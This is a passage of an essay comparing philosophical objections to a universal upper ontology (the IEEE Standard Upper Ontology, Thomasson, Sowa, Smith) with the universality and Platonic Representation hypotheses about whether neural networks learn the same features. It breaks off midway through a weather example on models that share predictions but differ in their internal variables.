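# Do the objections to a universal upper ontology predict whether neural networks learn the same features?

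## Upper ontologies, learned features, and what a prediction would require

An upper ontology is a formal list of very general categories and relations, such as object, process and property, meant to apply across all specialized fields. Engineers and philosophers have built several since the 1980s so that information keeps its meaning when databases and programs exchange it. Critics argue that no single list can serve everyone, because nobody has a neutral standpoint from which to choose it and because its categories are too basic to define.

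The universality hypothesis comes from interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks. It is the claim that separately trained networks learn the same features and the same computations built from them. A feature is roughly a property of the input that a network represents internally, such as the presence of a curve in a picture.

Research on upper ontologies and on learned features both raise the question of whether there is one natural way to divide up the world. If people cannot settle on a single set of basic categories, perhaps neural networks will not arrive at one either. But the critics of upper ontologies were writing about people and their databases, so each premise of their arguments has to be checked to see whether it also applies to networks.

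### What an upper ontology is for

Suppose two companies merge, and each has a database with a table labelled "employee". In the first, an employee is a kind of person, so each person has one row, which is deleted when they leave. In the second, an employee is a party to a contract, so someone with two part-time posts appears twice, and someone who left in 2019 is still listed with an end date. If the tables are combined, the number of rows is neither the number of people nor the number of contracts.

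In *Ontology* (2003), the philosopher Barry Smith describes databases that use identical labels with different meanings, or different labels with the same meaning, and calls this the Tower of Babel problem. It occurs even among banks, which all have checking accounts, loans and mortgages. Sowa reports in *Building, Sharing, and Merging Ontologies* that when two banks merge, their detailed specifications clash so badly that the new database simply holds the two old ones side by side.

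Ontologists call a type rigid if its instances cannot stop belonging to it without ceasing to exist. *Kinds and Roles* gives Person as an example of a rigid type and Employee as an example of a non-rigid one, since a person can leave a job and still exist. In the "employee" case, the first company has treated a role as if it were a kind of thing. An upper ontology could supply "person" as a type of object and "employment" as a relation between a person and an organisation, with a beginning and an end. Each company would then translate its own table into those terms.

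A common ontology is attractive because each database has to be translated only once. Translating directly between every pair of $n$ databases takes $n(n-1)/2$ translations, or 190 for twenty databases, while translating each into a common ontology takes twenty. In *Origins of The IEEE Standard Upper Ontology*, Niles and Pease list this saving among the purposes of the standard they were drafting, which they expected to contain between 1,000 and 2,500 terms.

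The contents of upper ontologies overlap a good deal. According to Adam Pease's 2026 Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Ontology and Information Systems*, all the prominent ones have some version of thing, physical, abstract, process, object, stuff, relation, property and function. Disagreements arise over what these words commit their users to. Niles and Pease describe a dispute on their project's mailing list over whether objects and processes differ in kind. On one view, an object is wholly present at each moment, while a process is spread out over time. On the other, everything is spread out over time, and a person is a long, thin region of space and time. Someone who takes the second view can treat an employee as the part of a person between hiring and leaving, and needs no separate category of roles. Niles and Pease conceded that a single consistent ontology might be unattainable,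 and their fallback was a common core with mutually inconsistent modules attached to it.

By 2003 Smith judged that the information-systems world had largely given up on building one shared ontology, even one limited to the top level. Work on more modest ontologies continued. Basic Formal Ontology, which Smith helped build, later became an international standard, but none of them has become the common default.

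### How researchers find features in a network

A neural network processes an input in layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers called its activations. If the list has $d$ numbers, each input corresponds to a point in a $d$-dimensional space, called the layer's activation space. A neuron corresponds to one position in the list, or one axis of the space.

Some neurons seem to represent a single property of the input, but others respond to several unrelated ones. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata et al., 2020) describes both kinds in InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs: some neurons respond to curves at particular angles, and one responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. So researchers usually model a feature as a direction in activation space, which is a weighted combination of neurons. A single neuron is the simplest case. To measure how strongly the feature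 with direction $\phi$ is present in an input $x$, they project the activations $h(x)$ onto it, which gives $\phi^\top h(x)$.

A space of $d$ dimensions has only $d$ mutually perpendicular directions but vastly more almost perpendicular ones, and a network may use these to represent many more features than it has neurons. Interpretability researchers call this superposition, and it remains a hypothesis for large language models. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), treats the idea that features are directions as a useful approximation with known exceptions. Its own definition of a feature allows any geometric structure in activation space, but requires that the structure both predict the presence of a concept and play a causal part in how the network handles that concept, so that strengthening or suppressing the feature changes the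 network's behaviour.

If the directions need not line up with the neurons, someone has to find them. The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that researchers train to rewrite another network's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned list. Its first equation describes the rewriting:

$$\hat h = W_{\text{out}}\,z, \qquad z = \sigma(W_{\text{in}}h + b_{\text{in}}).$$

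In words: multiply the activations $h$ by a learned matrix, add a learned offset, and apply a function $\sigma$ that typically turns negative values into zeros. The result, $z$, is a long list of coefficients, most of them zero. Then rebuild the activations as $\hat h$, a sum of the columns of $W_{\text{out}}$ weighted by those coefficients. Each column is a direction, and the full set of columns is the dictionary. The second equation is the quantity that training makes as small as possible, averaged over a large body of text or images:

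$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert h - \hat h\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z\rVert_1\right].$$

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second penalizes every direction in use by adding up the sizes of the coefficients, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Without the penalty, the autoencoder could use thousands of directions at once, and a researcher would learn little from any of them.

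For a layer with 4,000 neurons, a dictionary eight times as long would give 32,000 directions. Researchers then look at the inputs that activate each direction most strongly and infer what it stands for. They also choose the length of the dictionary and the value of $\lambda$, and nothing in the network under study determines either choice.

Chance also affects what a network learns. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) break a training run into an architecture, a body of data, a task, and a learning rule that starts from random weights. The seed is the number that fixes those starting weights and the run's other random choices, such as the order in which examples arrive. Comparing two networks that differ only in seed shows how much of what they learn depends on chance. A sparse autoencoder also has its own seed, so when two dictionaries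 fail to match, the networks may differ, or only the autoencoders may.

### The universality hypothesis

Olah and colleagues stated the hypothesis in its best-known form in 2020: "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." A circuit is a set of features and the weights that connect them. They offered the claim as speculation and compared it to the three claims about cells that the biologist Theodor Schwann made in 1839, one of which was badly wrong.

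Olah and colleagues had limited evidence, which they called anecdotal. They found curve detectors in four image networks of different design, and in the same networks they found a less obvious feature, a detector for boundaries between fine detail and smooth areas. Both are low-level features, the kind one would most expect to recur. They also explained that earlier reports of matching neurons had not settled the question because detectors for different things can be correlated. The activations of a fur texture detector and a dog body detector, for example, will rise and fall together on most photographs, so the two would look like a match. They thought researchers might be able to draw up a periodic table of visual features if universality held in its strongest sense, but would have to study a few important networks one at a time if it mostly failed.

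Later statements of the claim are narrower. Olah and colleagues wrote "across models and tasks", but Barez and colleagues refer to models trained on similar tasks, and *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich, 2025) refers to networks trained for one given task. This matters for the comparison with ontologies because arguments from differing purposes are much stronger when the tasks differ.

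Barez and colleagues also distinguish a weak form of the hypothesis, in which the same computations recur but may be encoded differently, from a strong form, in which the internal representations themselves approach one shared form. InceptionV1 has a neuron that detects cars from windows above and wheels below. In the next layer, the car feature is spread over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. A second network could assemble cars from the same parts but keep the result in a neuron of its own. The two networks would share a computation, as weak universality requires, but their representations would differ. The car direction would overlap with dog directions in InceptionV1 and be at right angles to them in the second network, and no reordering of neurons or rotation of the space could remove that difference.

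Barez and colleagues find that attention patterns, features and circuits that recur across models support weak universality. They find less support for the strong form. Its best-known version is the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the 2024 claim that more capable networks converge on one shared statistical model of reality. The evidence for this hypothesis comes mostly from similarity metrics, which score how alike two networks' activations are on the same inputs, and recent studies have found that evidence fragile.

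### Adopting and converging

People who build upper ontologies want others to adopt them. Gruber (1993), in *Toward Principles for the Design of Ontologies Used for Knowledge Sharing*, treats an ontology as a way of specifying agreements so that programs can share knowledge. Niles and Pease say they are building an engineering artifact, and leave the nature of ultimate reality to philosophers. Such a project can fail for reasons that have little to do with how the world divides into categories. Smith thought communities would accept an ontology only if it was neutral between them, and that such neutrality was hard to combine with breadth and expressive power. Smith also blamed commercial deadlines, which changed the requirements too quickly for ontologists to keep up.

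The universality hypothesis concerns what networks learn. Training doesn't involve asking a network to accept a category, and two networks trained separately can't exchange information to settle on shared categories.

Agreement and convergence can also come apart, in both directions. The merged banks do end up with one set of account types, but only, as Sowa describes it, by closing one bank's accounts and opening new ones in the other's format. That is agreement without convergence. For the reverse, Sowa recounts how Gottlob Frege in 1879 and Charles Sanders Peirce in 1883 independently devised notations for logic. One was a system of trees and the other a kind of algebra, and anything written in either translates into the other without loss. Neither had to accept the other's proposal. (It is also a fair picture of weak universality without the strong kind.)

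The contrast is a little too neat. Olah and colleagues meant their claims to be normative as well as empirical, covering how it is useful to understand networks as well as what networks are like. And a researcher who chooses how many entries a dictionary has is choosing a vocabulary, much as an ontologist does. Adoption therefore plays a part in describing a network, even though it played none in the training run.

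### When an objection would predict something

An objection to upper ontologies can predict something about networks only if its premise is true of networks. Some premises clearly are not. Commercial deadlines may explain why companies never settled on a shared ontology, but they have no counterpart in a training run. The premise that every classification starts from some standpoint is harder to assess because it first requires defining a network's standpoint. The closest candidate is the combination of architecture, data and task. Under that definition, two networks that differ only in seed share a standpoint, so an argument from differing standpoints gives no reason to expect them to learn different features.

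The lack of a neutral standpoint is a real obstacle to agreement among people, because a community that has to give up its categories can demand a reason, and no neutral reason is available. Networks learn features without having to agree on them. So even if every network has a standpoint and none is neutral, concluding that their features will not converge requires a further premise, that different standpoints push learned features apart. That is an empirical claim, and it is not obviously right. For example, a payroll office and a security desk use staff records for different purposes, but both need to tell one person from another.

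Finally, the resulting expectation has to differ from those that follow from rival views. The results reported by Klabunde and colleagues fit three such views, so they give no reason to prefer any of them. The researchers tested an earlier claim that image classifiers trained to resist small, deliberate distortions of their input all become alike. On ImageNet1k, a large collection of photographs, the networks' representations grew more similar as robustness increased, although their predictions agreed less often. On two smaller collections, most of the similarity measures showed no such trend for ordinary images. A critic of universal categories could count the missing trend as divergence. Someone who thinks the world itself fixes the features could reply that small collections expose a network to too little of the world, and someone who thinks goals and circumstances fix them would have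 expected the results to depend on the data.

A sharper test would vary the standpoint by training capable networks on different data for different tasks. If their features still matched, that would count against anyone who had predicted that features would diverge because there is no neutral standpoint. If the features differed, the critic would still have to show that the objection had predicted this better than the simpler idea that networks learn whatever features are useful for their data and tasks.

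## The argument that no neutral standpoint exists, and the replies to it

Philosophers have proposed lists of the highest categories since Aristotle and have never agreed on one. Amie Thomasson bases an argument on this disagreement in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Categories* (2004), and people who build ontologies for databases have debated versions of that argument for decades.

### The argument in steps

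Anyone who publishes a list of categories seems to assume there is one right list. Reinhardt Grossmann wanted a list with everything in its proper place, and Ingvar Johansson wanted all the most abstract categories that a true description of the world requires. But the lists differ, even in length. Aristotle had ten categories, Kant twelve, Johansson nine and Grossmann eight. E. J. Lowe argues for four: objects, kinds, attributes and modes, where a mode is a single instance of a property, such as one dog's four-leggedness. Laurie Paul argues for only one. Philosophers also disagree about which division comes first. Descartes began with the extended and the thinking, Roderick Chisholm with the contingent and the necessary, and Joshua Hoffman and Gary Rosenkrantz with the concrete and the abstract.

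If only one list of categories can be right, most of these are wrong, and Thomasson asks how we could tell which one is right. A list should clearly be exhaustive, so that everything has a place, and its categories should be mutually exclusive, so that nothing belongs to two. It is hard to show that a list meets even these requirements. On one prominent reading, Aristotle found his ten categories by considering what kinds of question one can ask about a thing (what is it? how much?), and nobody can be sure of having thought of every kind.

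The bigger trouble is that the requirements are far too easy to meet. Take any property at all. Everything either has it or lacks it, so every property gives an exhaustive and exclusive division of the whole world. Here are three such divisions of the same ten items:

| Question | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| Does it have a place in space and time? | horse, mountain, banknote, thunderstorm, eclipse, wedding, football match | the number seven, the play *Hamlet*, the rules of chess |
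| Does it depend on minds for its existence? | banknote, wedding, football match, the play *Hamlet*, the rules of chess | horse, mountain, thunderstorm, eclipse, the number seven |
| Does it unfold over time? | thunderstorm, eclipse, wedding, football match | horse, mountain, banknote, the number seven, the play *Hamlet*, the rules of chess |

Each row places all ten items exactly once. The first division separates the horse from the number seven, while the other two group them together. There are $2^9 - 1 = 511$ ways to split ten items into two groups, and 115,975 ways to sort them into any number of groups. Most would be silly, but neither requirement rules them out.

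A further requirement might do so, such as asking for the simplest division or the one that matters most. But a calendar program needs the third division and a copyright office the second, so what matters most depends on the user. Critics bring in the standpoint here. A typical wording comes from an unsigned encyclopedia article that Schuman (2016), in *Wikipedia on upper ontology*, shared with the Ontolog Forum, an online discussion group for ontologists. According to the article, an ontology is a cultural artifact, so nobody has a purely objective perspective from which to survey all concepts and derive one standard.

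This last step is less secure than the ones before it. Logic establishes that divisions are endless, but the fact that nobody has found a neutral way to choose among them describes only the search so far. The variety of lists may reflect the philosophers more than the world. Stephan Körner and R. G. Collingwood both treated a thinker's categories as a sign of their presuppositions. Gnoli and Szostak, in *Universality is Inescapable*, cite work by Collins showing that scepticism tends to arise whenever too many schools of thought compete. In such a period, people would doubt that a right answer exists whether or not there was one.

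### Convenience and purpose

Jan Westerhoff accepts that there is no unique set of categories. In a 2005 book that Thomasson discusses, Westerhoff compares categories to the axioms of a mathematical theory. Logicians can take "not" and "or" as basic and define "A and B" as "not (not-A or not-B)", or they can take "not" and "and" as basic and define "or". Both approaches lead to the same truths, and the choice between them is "primarily a matter of convenience". Westerhoff concludes that categories are the most fundamental parts of our systematization of the world, not of the world itself.

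In this comparison, two logicians with different axioms disagree only about where to begin. If categories are like axioms, people with different categories could still hold all the same beliefs. By analogy, two networks could carry the same information along different directions in their activation spaces, which would fit weak universality but not strong universality.

Bueno, Busch and Shalkowski (2015), in *The No-Category Ontology*, go further and deny that there are any fundamental categories. They argue against Lowe, who holds that all four of his categories are indispensable, in particular for explaining what laws of nature are, and reply that philosophers have managed without each one. Structural realists do without objects at the fundamental level. Nominalists do without universals. They agree that all red things are red but deny that redness is an additional thing that red things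 share. The paper concludes that this leaves only concepts, which people can always revise.

But Bueno and colleagues don't object to saying that there are lions, tigers and bears, or that all of them are carnivorous. They are sceptical about the top of the hierarchy, and the features that researchers have reported in image networks, such as curves, fur and cat faces, are far below it.

In January 2021 Martin Horsch told a mailing list on web data that different upper ontologies reflect different points of view, each with advantages and disadvantages. McNaughton (2021), who edits a journal on information technology in the oil industry, replied that this seems true at every level. If the top level is impossible, why are the levels below it possible? Either the argument that no neutral standpoint exists also rules out the ordinary classifications that people share every day, or something other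 than standpoint sets the top level apart. One possibility is that its terms are too basic to define, but that is a separate objection.

Sowa (2019), in *Why a single unified ontology is impossible*, argues from the variety of people's purposes. His example is a study of how flightless birds evolved, which needed developmental biologists, statisticians, population geneticists and ornithologists. He infers that an ontology specialized for one purpose needs to be supplemented with ontologies designed for others, so people should unify ontologies problem by problem. He thinks WordNet, a database of English word meanings, is more useful for relating ontologies than any top level that favors one choice over infinitely many others. He concedes that none of this proves a universal ontology impossible.

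The birds are an odd example for this purpose. The specialists did manage to work together, presumably because they could all recognize a wing or a breastbone. And the article Sowa quotes is about convergence. Flightlessness seems to have evolved many times, and separate lineages ended up with similar bodies, with smaller wings and no keel on the breastbone to anchor flight muscles. Biologists wanted to know whether the same genetic changes had produced these bodies each time, which is much like asking whether networks that share a computation also encode it the same way.

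Patrick Stingley replied to Sowa that a single ontology must be possible, because the Suggested Upper Merged Ontology (SUMO) exists. He added that all ontologies already belong to one larger ontology, since they all start from a class called Thing. But SUMO's existence shows only that people can build such an ontology, not that it is the right one or that others will use it. Sharing a class called Thing also creates little agreement, since, as Pease points out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an ontology that contained only Entity and Relation would make virtually no commitments and have little use.

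### Different schemes need not conflict

Defenders have better answers than Stingley's. One is that schemes can differ without contradicting each other. A banknote has a place in space and time, depends on minds and does not unfold over time, and all three statements can be true together. Pease argues in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that a supposed conflict between two models of the world is an unverified hypothesis until someone derives a contradiction in formal logic. *IEEE standard upper ontology* (Pease and Niles, 2002) summarizes a debate in which supporters of a single ontology made a similar point, saying that nobody had yet shown that there were two inconsistent and equally valid theories that an engineering ontology ought to include.

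This puts the burden of proof on the critics, but failing to find a contradiction does not always establish consistency. A program searching for one in first-order logic, the standard logic of "all" and "some", may run forever if none exists. More importantly, the critics' main argument doesn't require the schemes to be inconsistent. Thomasson's complaint is that too many divisions meet the requirements, which can be true even if all the divisions are compatible.

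For people who want to exchange data, though, compatibility is most of what matters. Patrick Cassidy gave an example in the discussion that Schuman started. SUMO had no class of mothers, but it did have a relation between a woman and her child. Another ontology might have the class. One axiom connects them:

$$\forall x\,\big(\text{Mother}(x) \leftrightarrow \exists y\;\text{mother}(x,y)\big).$$

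Someone belongs to the class Mother exactly when she is somebody's mother. Going from the relation to the class loses information, since a list of mothers does not record who their children are. But the two schemes don't contradict each other, and a database that uses the relation can serve users of both.

Cassidy thinks a shared set of basic terms could connect many ontologies in this way. Theories that really contradict each other can be kept in separate compartments. Cyc, a very large collection of common-sense knowledge begun in 1984, is divided, for example, into "microtheories" that need not be consistent with one another.

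Cassidy also points out that people will learn a common language if they have enough reason to. Chinese scientists speak Chinese to each other and English at international conferences, even though English is not neutral. So a common ontology might need only a large enough community of users. That is a good answer for people who build databases, but accepting it means giving up the claim that the shared categories are the right ones.

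### Several divisions at once

Some philosophers have avoided choosing between divisions by using several together. Edmund Husserl classified things separately by their form and by their material nature, and Roman Ingarden added their mode of being. A sculpture, for example, is an object in form, a work of art by nature, and something that depends on consciousness in its mode of being. Thomasson's own system classifies a thing separately by how it depends on mental states and by how it depends on things located in space and time.

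This approach answers the questions in all three rows of the table for each item, so nobody has to decide which question comes first. There are $2^3 = 8$ possible combinations of answers, and the ten items use six of them. The horse and the mountain have the same combination, while no other item shares the number seven's.

But someone still has to decide which questions to ask. Thomasson allows that there may be no limit to the number of dimensions, and twenty yes-or-no questions already give more than a million combinations.

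This reply matters most for neural networks. Philosophers disagree largely about which single top-level category a thing belongs to. If features are directions in activation space, a network does not have to put each input in a single category. One photograph can activate features for fur, grass and a curved edge at the same time. So the dispute over which division comes first has no obvious counterpart in a network. The choice of dimensions does have a counterpart, because a layer can represent only a limited number of features well, and training has to favour some over others.

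Gnoli and Szostak, who defend universal classification in libraries, think the theoretical arguments on both sides have merit but none is decisive. They would rather ask how much universality is possible. They accept that existing systems are biased. For example, the Korean edition of the Dewey Decimal Classification needed to list calligraphy among the major arts, although it is not considered one in the West. But they reject Hjørland's view that concepts belong to particular theories, so that groups with different theories cannot understand them well. They reply that people in different fields communicate regularly, and that philosophers have failed to define "freedom" precisely even among themselves. If that much ambiguity made classification impossible, specialists could not classify their own fields either.

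They propose asking people from different backgrounds to define randomly selected terms, then comparing the definitions. Interpretability researchers can run a more controlled version of this test because they can give two networks identical inputs and record the activations.

### The IEEE Standard Upper Ontology

The IEEE, a professional body that also sets engineering standards, hosted the best-documented attempt to agree on an upper ontology. It began as an e-mail list in May 2000 and became an official standards project that December. When Pease and Niles reported on its progress, the list had 170 subscribers from government, universities and industry, who had exchanged more than 6,000 messages.

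Some subscribers wanted to build a single, consistent ontology, while others wanted a lattice of theories, a branching arrangement in which each theory is consistent in itself but may contradict theories on other branches. Supporters of the single ontology said it would be easier to maintain and use, and pointed out that Cyc had no alternative theories. Supporters of the lattice said that the world can be modeled in incompatible but equally valid ways, and that nobody can legislate a choice between them. They also said that groups with one viewpoint would not use an ontology that assumed another. That could be true even if one of the viewpoints were correct.

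The project ended up with a proposal for each camp. SUMO was a single ontology made by merging publicly available ones. The Information Flow Framework used category theory, a branch of mathematics, to represent relations between many ontologies.

The dispute over whether objects differ in kind from processes was one of the group's central debates. Suppose that a man called Joe loses an arm at time $T$. If objects are wholly present at each moment, then the man before $T$ and the man after $T$ are the same object, Joe. But identical things have all their properties in common:

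$$x = y \;\rightarrow\; \forall F\,(Fx \leftrightarrow Fy).$$

Joe before $T$ has the arm and Joe after $T$ does not, so they cannot be identical after all. The rival view avoids the contradiction by treating Joe as spread out over time. An earlier part of Joe has the arm and a later part lacks it, and different parts of a thing can have different properties.

People who think Joe is wholly present at each moment can avoid the contradiction too, by attaching times to his properties. Semy, Pulvermacher and Obrst (2004), in *Toward the Use of an Upper Ontology*, describe both options for a soldier who loses an arm. In symbols, the choice is between

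$$\text{HasArm}(\text{joe}, t) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \text{HasArm}(\text{joe}_t),$$

where the first says that Joe has the arm at time $t$, and the second that the part of Joe at time $t$ has it. A medical record would contain the same name, date and injury either way, and a program could convert one form into the other. Pease and Niles mention the possibility that the two views, deeply different in theory, would never lead to a contradiction in the applications the standard was meant for.

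Semy and colleagues at the MITRE Corporation found some support for this in a study of software for tracking tanks on a battlefield. Properties there change with every sensor report, which seemed to favour treating things as spread out over time. But SUMO, Cyc and two other upper ontologies all had some way of representing such things, so the requirement gave no reason to choose one over another.

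Other differences do affect the data. One kind of ontology treats a clay vase on a shelf as two objects in the same place, the vase and the clay, and the vase ceases to exist when it breaks. Another kind treats it as a single object that loses its vase shape. Databases built on the two ontologies will therefore differ on how many objects are on the shelf and on whether any has ceased to exist. As with the two "employee" tables, someone has to notice this before combining the data.

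The IEEE group's discussion of signs and meanings became less controversial after members worked from a concrete example. They considered *Hamlet* as a printed edition, a copy of that edition, a performance, a video of a performance, and the content of the play. This led to several new relations, including one that holds between the English and Russian editions of the same novel. The result partly supports Sowa's advice to start from particular problems, although the new relations were general.

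### What became of the single standard

By September 2004 the IEEE group was considering three candidates, the third of which was Cyc's upper level. Semy and colleagues found no agreed standard and few proven implementations. They thought there might never be a single correct answer, and that the best theoretical approach might depend on the situation. Their formal evaluation covered only licensing, structure and maturity, not each ontology's choices about what exists. They preferred DOLCE, whose developers did not intend it as the single standard. They also expected even experienced engineers to find upper ontologies difficult to use, because there was little guidance on how each choice would affect their work.

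Smith, who had by then declared the single ontology largely abandoned, blamed its failure partly on ontologists being too tolerant, not on the lack of a neutral standpoint. In his view, they treated every group's way of dividing up its subject as equally good, including ways based on error, myth or hype. A top level that fitted all of them would be a common denominator of true and false theories, and Smith thought attempts to build one that way were bound to fail. He thought good ways of dividing up a subject are "transparent to reality" and so have a reasonable chance of fitting together.

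Smith's example from accounting is a hard case for this view. American and international accounting standards often put the same costs under different headings, and nobody had found an algorithm for converting between them, because so much depended on case law and accountants' judgement. Smith argues that ontologists can link the two standards only by looking at the people and transactions that both describe. If so, those people and transactions could provide the common reference that a neutral standpoint was supposed to provide. But cost headings are products of law and accounting practice, and looking at the transactions had not yet produced a conversion.

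Later standards cover several top-level ontologies rather than one. The International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission publish a joint series on them, numbered 21838. Part 1, ISO/IEC (2021), sets out the characteristics that a top-level ontology must have. Part 2, ISO/IEC (2021), covers Basic Formal Ontology; Part 3, from 2023, covers DOLCE; and Part 4, ISO/IEC (2023), covers TUpper. A draft Part 5, ISO/IEC (2026), would add the Unified Foundational Ontology, and was open for public comment until August 31, 2026. Hodkiewicz and Neumann, in *Ontology-based Interoperability for Industrial Data*, describe another, the Industrial Data Ontology, which belongs to a separate ISO series and was due for publication in 2026.

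No single upper ontology became the standard, but upper ontologies are still used. Jansen and Smith (2025), in *Categories in Top-Level Ontologies*, write that referring to one is now common in applied ontology. In the 2016 discussion, Michael Brunnbauer noted that the encyclopedia article Schuman had shared listed 17 upper ontologies, which he thought supported the critics. Hans Teijgeler replied that he had added another.

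### Which obstacles would a correct list remove?

Many of the obstacles to a universal upper ontology would remain even if there were exactly one correct list of categories. In the message that McNaughton answered, Horsch gave four reasons why there were so many upper ontologies. Three of them could be true even if one of the existing ontologies were exactly right: no authority can make everyone adopt the same standard; having many is not a major problem, since databases in particular fields will differ anyway and people need ways of handling that; and an ontology never disappears once somebody has developed it. The same goes for Cyc's licensing restrictions and the effort of learning a large ontology. Like commercial deadlines, these obstacles give no reason to expect neural networks to learn different features.

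Horsch's remaining reason is that an upper ontology commits its users to a view of what can exist, and the merits of each view depend on what one wants to do. This is close to Sowa's argument from purposes, and it could also apply to neural networks. If so, networks trained for different tasks would learn different features, to the extent that those tasks reward different distinctions.

Robert Colomb, whom Semy and colleagues quote, doubted that universal ontologies could connect information systems, because those systems deal largely with institutional facts, such as accounting rules, which vary enormously with context. If Colomb is right, the difficulty comes from the subject matter and should be smaller for subjects that people did not create. One might then expect networks trained on data from different countries to learn more similar features for edges and animals than for tax categories.

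Thomasson's point about endless divisions applies more widely than the argument from differing standpoints, because it could matter even for two networks that differ only in seed and so share a standpoint. If several sets of features would serve the task equally well, the seed could determine which set each network learns. How often that happens depends on how many sets are equally good. There are 511 ways to split the ten items into two groups, but most of those splits would do little to help a network predict which of the items could appear in a photograph.

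## The view that the world itself fixes the features networks learn

If few ways of grouping things are useful for prediction, the structure of the world may lead every network that predicts it well to learn much the same features, whatever its architecture, data or task. The lack of a neutral standpoint would then make it hard for committees of ontologists to agree on categories, but it would not stop networks from learning the same features.

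Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, argued that networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality even when their training objectives, data and kinds of input differ. The name compares photographs and sentences to the shadows in Plato's allegory of the cave, which are all that the prisoners see of real things. A photograph of a red ball on grass and its caption both come from the same scene, so a network that models photographs well and a network that models captions well should both come to represent that scene.

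Huh and colleagues compare networks by which inputs they treat as alike. If $f(x)$ is the list of activations that a network produces for input $x$, the similarity of two inputs is

$$K(x_i,x_j)=\langle f(x_i),f(x_j)\rangle,$$

which means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. The full table of these scores is the network's kernel. Rotating the activation space changes what each neuron responds to but leaves every score the same, so two networks could have identical kernels without having a single matching neuron.

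### Three pressures on training

Huh and colleagues give three reasons why training might push networks together. One is that modern networks have to do many tasks. A network that has to serve both a calendar program and a copyright office, for example, needs to represent both whether things unfold over time and whether they depend on minds. Each further task rules out some representations, so fewer are good enough for a thousand tasks than for ten. This is a direct reply to the standpoint objection, since a network trained on calendars, contracts and everything else in effect takes up many standpoints at once. (It is not the only way to explain convergence: Bosch, Sommers and colleagues (2026), in *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis*, attribute it to overlapping needs and circumstances.)

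Huh and colleagues also expect larger networks to learn more similar representations. If there is a single best representation, two small networks may both be unable to learn it and end up with different approximations, while two large ones can both learn it. But this argument assumes that a best representation exists, which a critic of universal categories would deny.

Greater size could also lead networks to learn different features, because a bigger network has more ways to compute the same outputs. Huh and colleagues think that a bias towards simple solutions counters this effect in deep networks, and that the bias is stronger in larger ones. Part of this bias may come from weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights. But what counts as simple depends on the architecture. Some image networks apply the same detector at every position in the picture, so finding a curve anywhere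 is no more complex for them than finding it in one corner. A network without that design has to learn a separate detector for each position.

### A world where convergence follows

Huh and colleagues also describe an idealized world in which they can derive convergence mathematically. It consists of a sequence of separate events. Every event has exactly one picture and one sentence, and no two events share either. A network receives pairs of observations and learns to tell those that occurred close together in time from those drawn at random. With enough data and a smooth enough world, the best it can do is to make its similarity scores satisfy

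$$\langle f(x_a),f(x_b)\rangle=\log\frac{P(x_a,x_b)}{P(x_a)\,P(x_b)}+c.$$

Here $P(x_a,x_b)$ is the probability that the two observations occur within a certain window of time, and $c$ is a constant. The logarithm measures how much more often they occur together than they would by chance. Suppose lightning and thunder each occur in 1% of moments. If they were unrelated, they would coincide in 0.01% of moments. If they coincide in 0.5%, which is fifty times as often, the logarithm is about 3.9.

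Pictures and sentences both correspond one-to-one with events, so each picture, such as the one of lightning, is exactly as common as the sentence about the same event. The right-hand side of the equation is therefore the same for both networks, and they learn the same kernel, apart from the constant, even though neither was trained on the other's data.

Colours provide a small real-world check. Huh and colleagues arranged colours by how often they occur near each other in a collection of small photographs. Language models trained only on text gave roughly the same arrangement, and both arrangements resembled human judgements of which colours look alike.

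But even the idealized derivation requires someone to choose the length of the window. A window of a few seconds puts lightning close to thunder, while one of several months also puts it close to harvests and school holidays. Two networks with different windows would therefore learn different similarities from the same world.

### Limits of the hypothesis

Real observations do not correspond one-to-one with events. Touching a ball reveals its shape but not its colour. Huh and colleagues ask whether language could convey what it is like to watch a total solar eclipse, and how a picture could convey a belief in freedom of speech. They accept that networks given different information cannot learn identical representations, and suggest a weaker version of the hypothesis, in which alignment rises only to a limit set by the information the inputs share and the capacity of each network. In a preliminary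 test, more detailed captions did lead to representations more like those of the corresponding images.

The argument also applies only to systems that must do well at many tasks. Huh and colleagues think a system that predicts the shapes of proteins may share little with one that keeps a car in its lane. They add that researchers could be causing some of the convergence by trying to make systems that reason like people and by choosing designs that suit the available chips. Similar features would then be evidence about AI research rather than the structure of the world.

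Huh and colleagues compared language models with vision models and found that more capable models were more alike, but the similarity score reached only 0.16 out of a possible 1. They left open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference. Researchers also disagree about how to measure this similarity, for example in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026).

There is also a philosophical objection. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) points out that a statistical model of reality, as Huh and colleagues describe it, is not a representation, so representations cannot converge to it. This is a fair criticism of the wording, but the derivation still holds. In the idealized world, the two kernels become equal, and the probabilities of events determine their common form.

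*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) distinguishes a modest reading of the hypothesis, on which networks approach a shared statistical model of whatever produces their data, from a strong one, on which they recover the structure of reality itself. The paper also warns that some of the apparent alignment may come from spurious correlations. The modest reading, if true, is enough to refute the prediction that networks will diverge, but justifying a universal upper ontology would require the strong one.

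### The same predictions from different variables

Even if two networks model their data equally well, their internal variables could differ. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, trace this problem to the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, who wrote in 1975 about theories that fit exactly the same observations.

Two neighbouring towns each have rain on half of all days, and they have the same weather on 90% of days. Alice's model picks the eastern town's weather at random, then copies it to the western town with a 10% chance of switching it. Bob's model starts with the western town and copies eastwards. A third model could start with regional weather, from which each town independently differs on about 5.3% of days. All three models give the same probability to every combination of wet and dry, so no weather record could be evidence for one over the others. Yet Alice's starting variable,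 the eastern town's weather, matches Bob's, the western town's weather, on only 90% of days.

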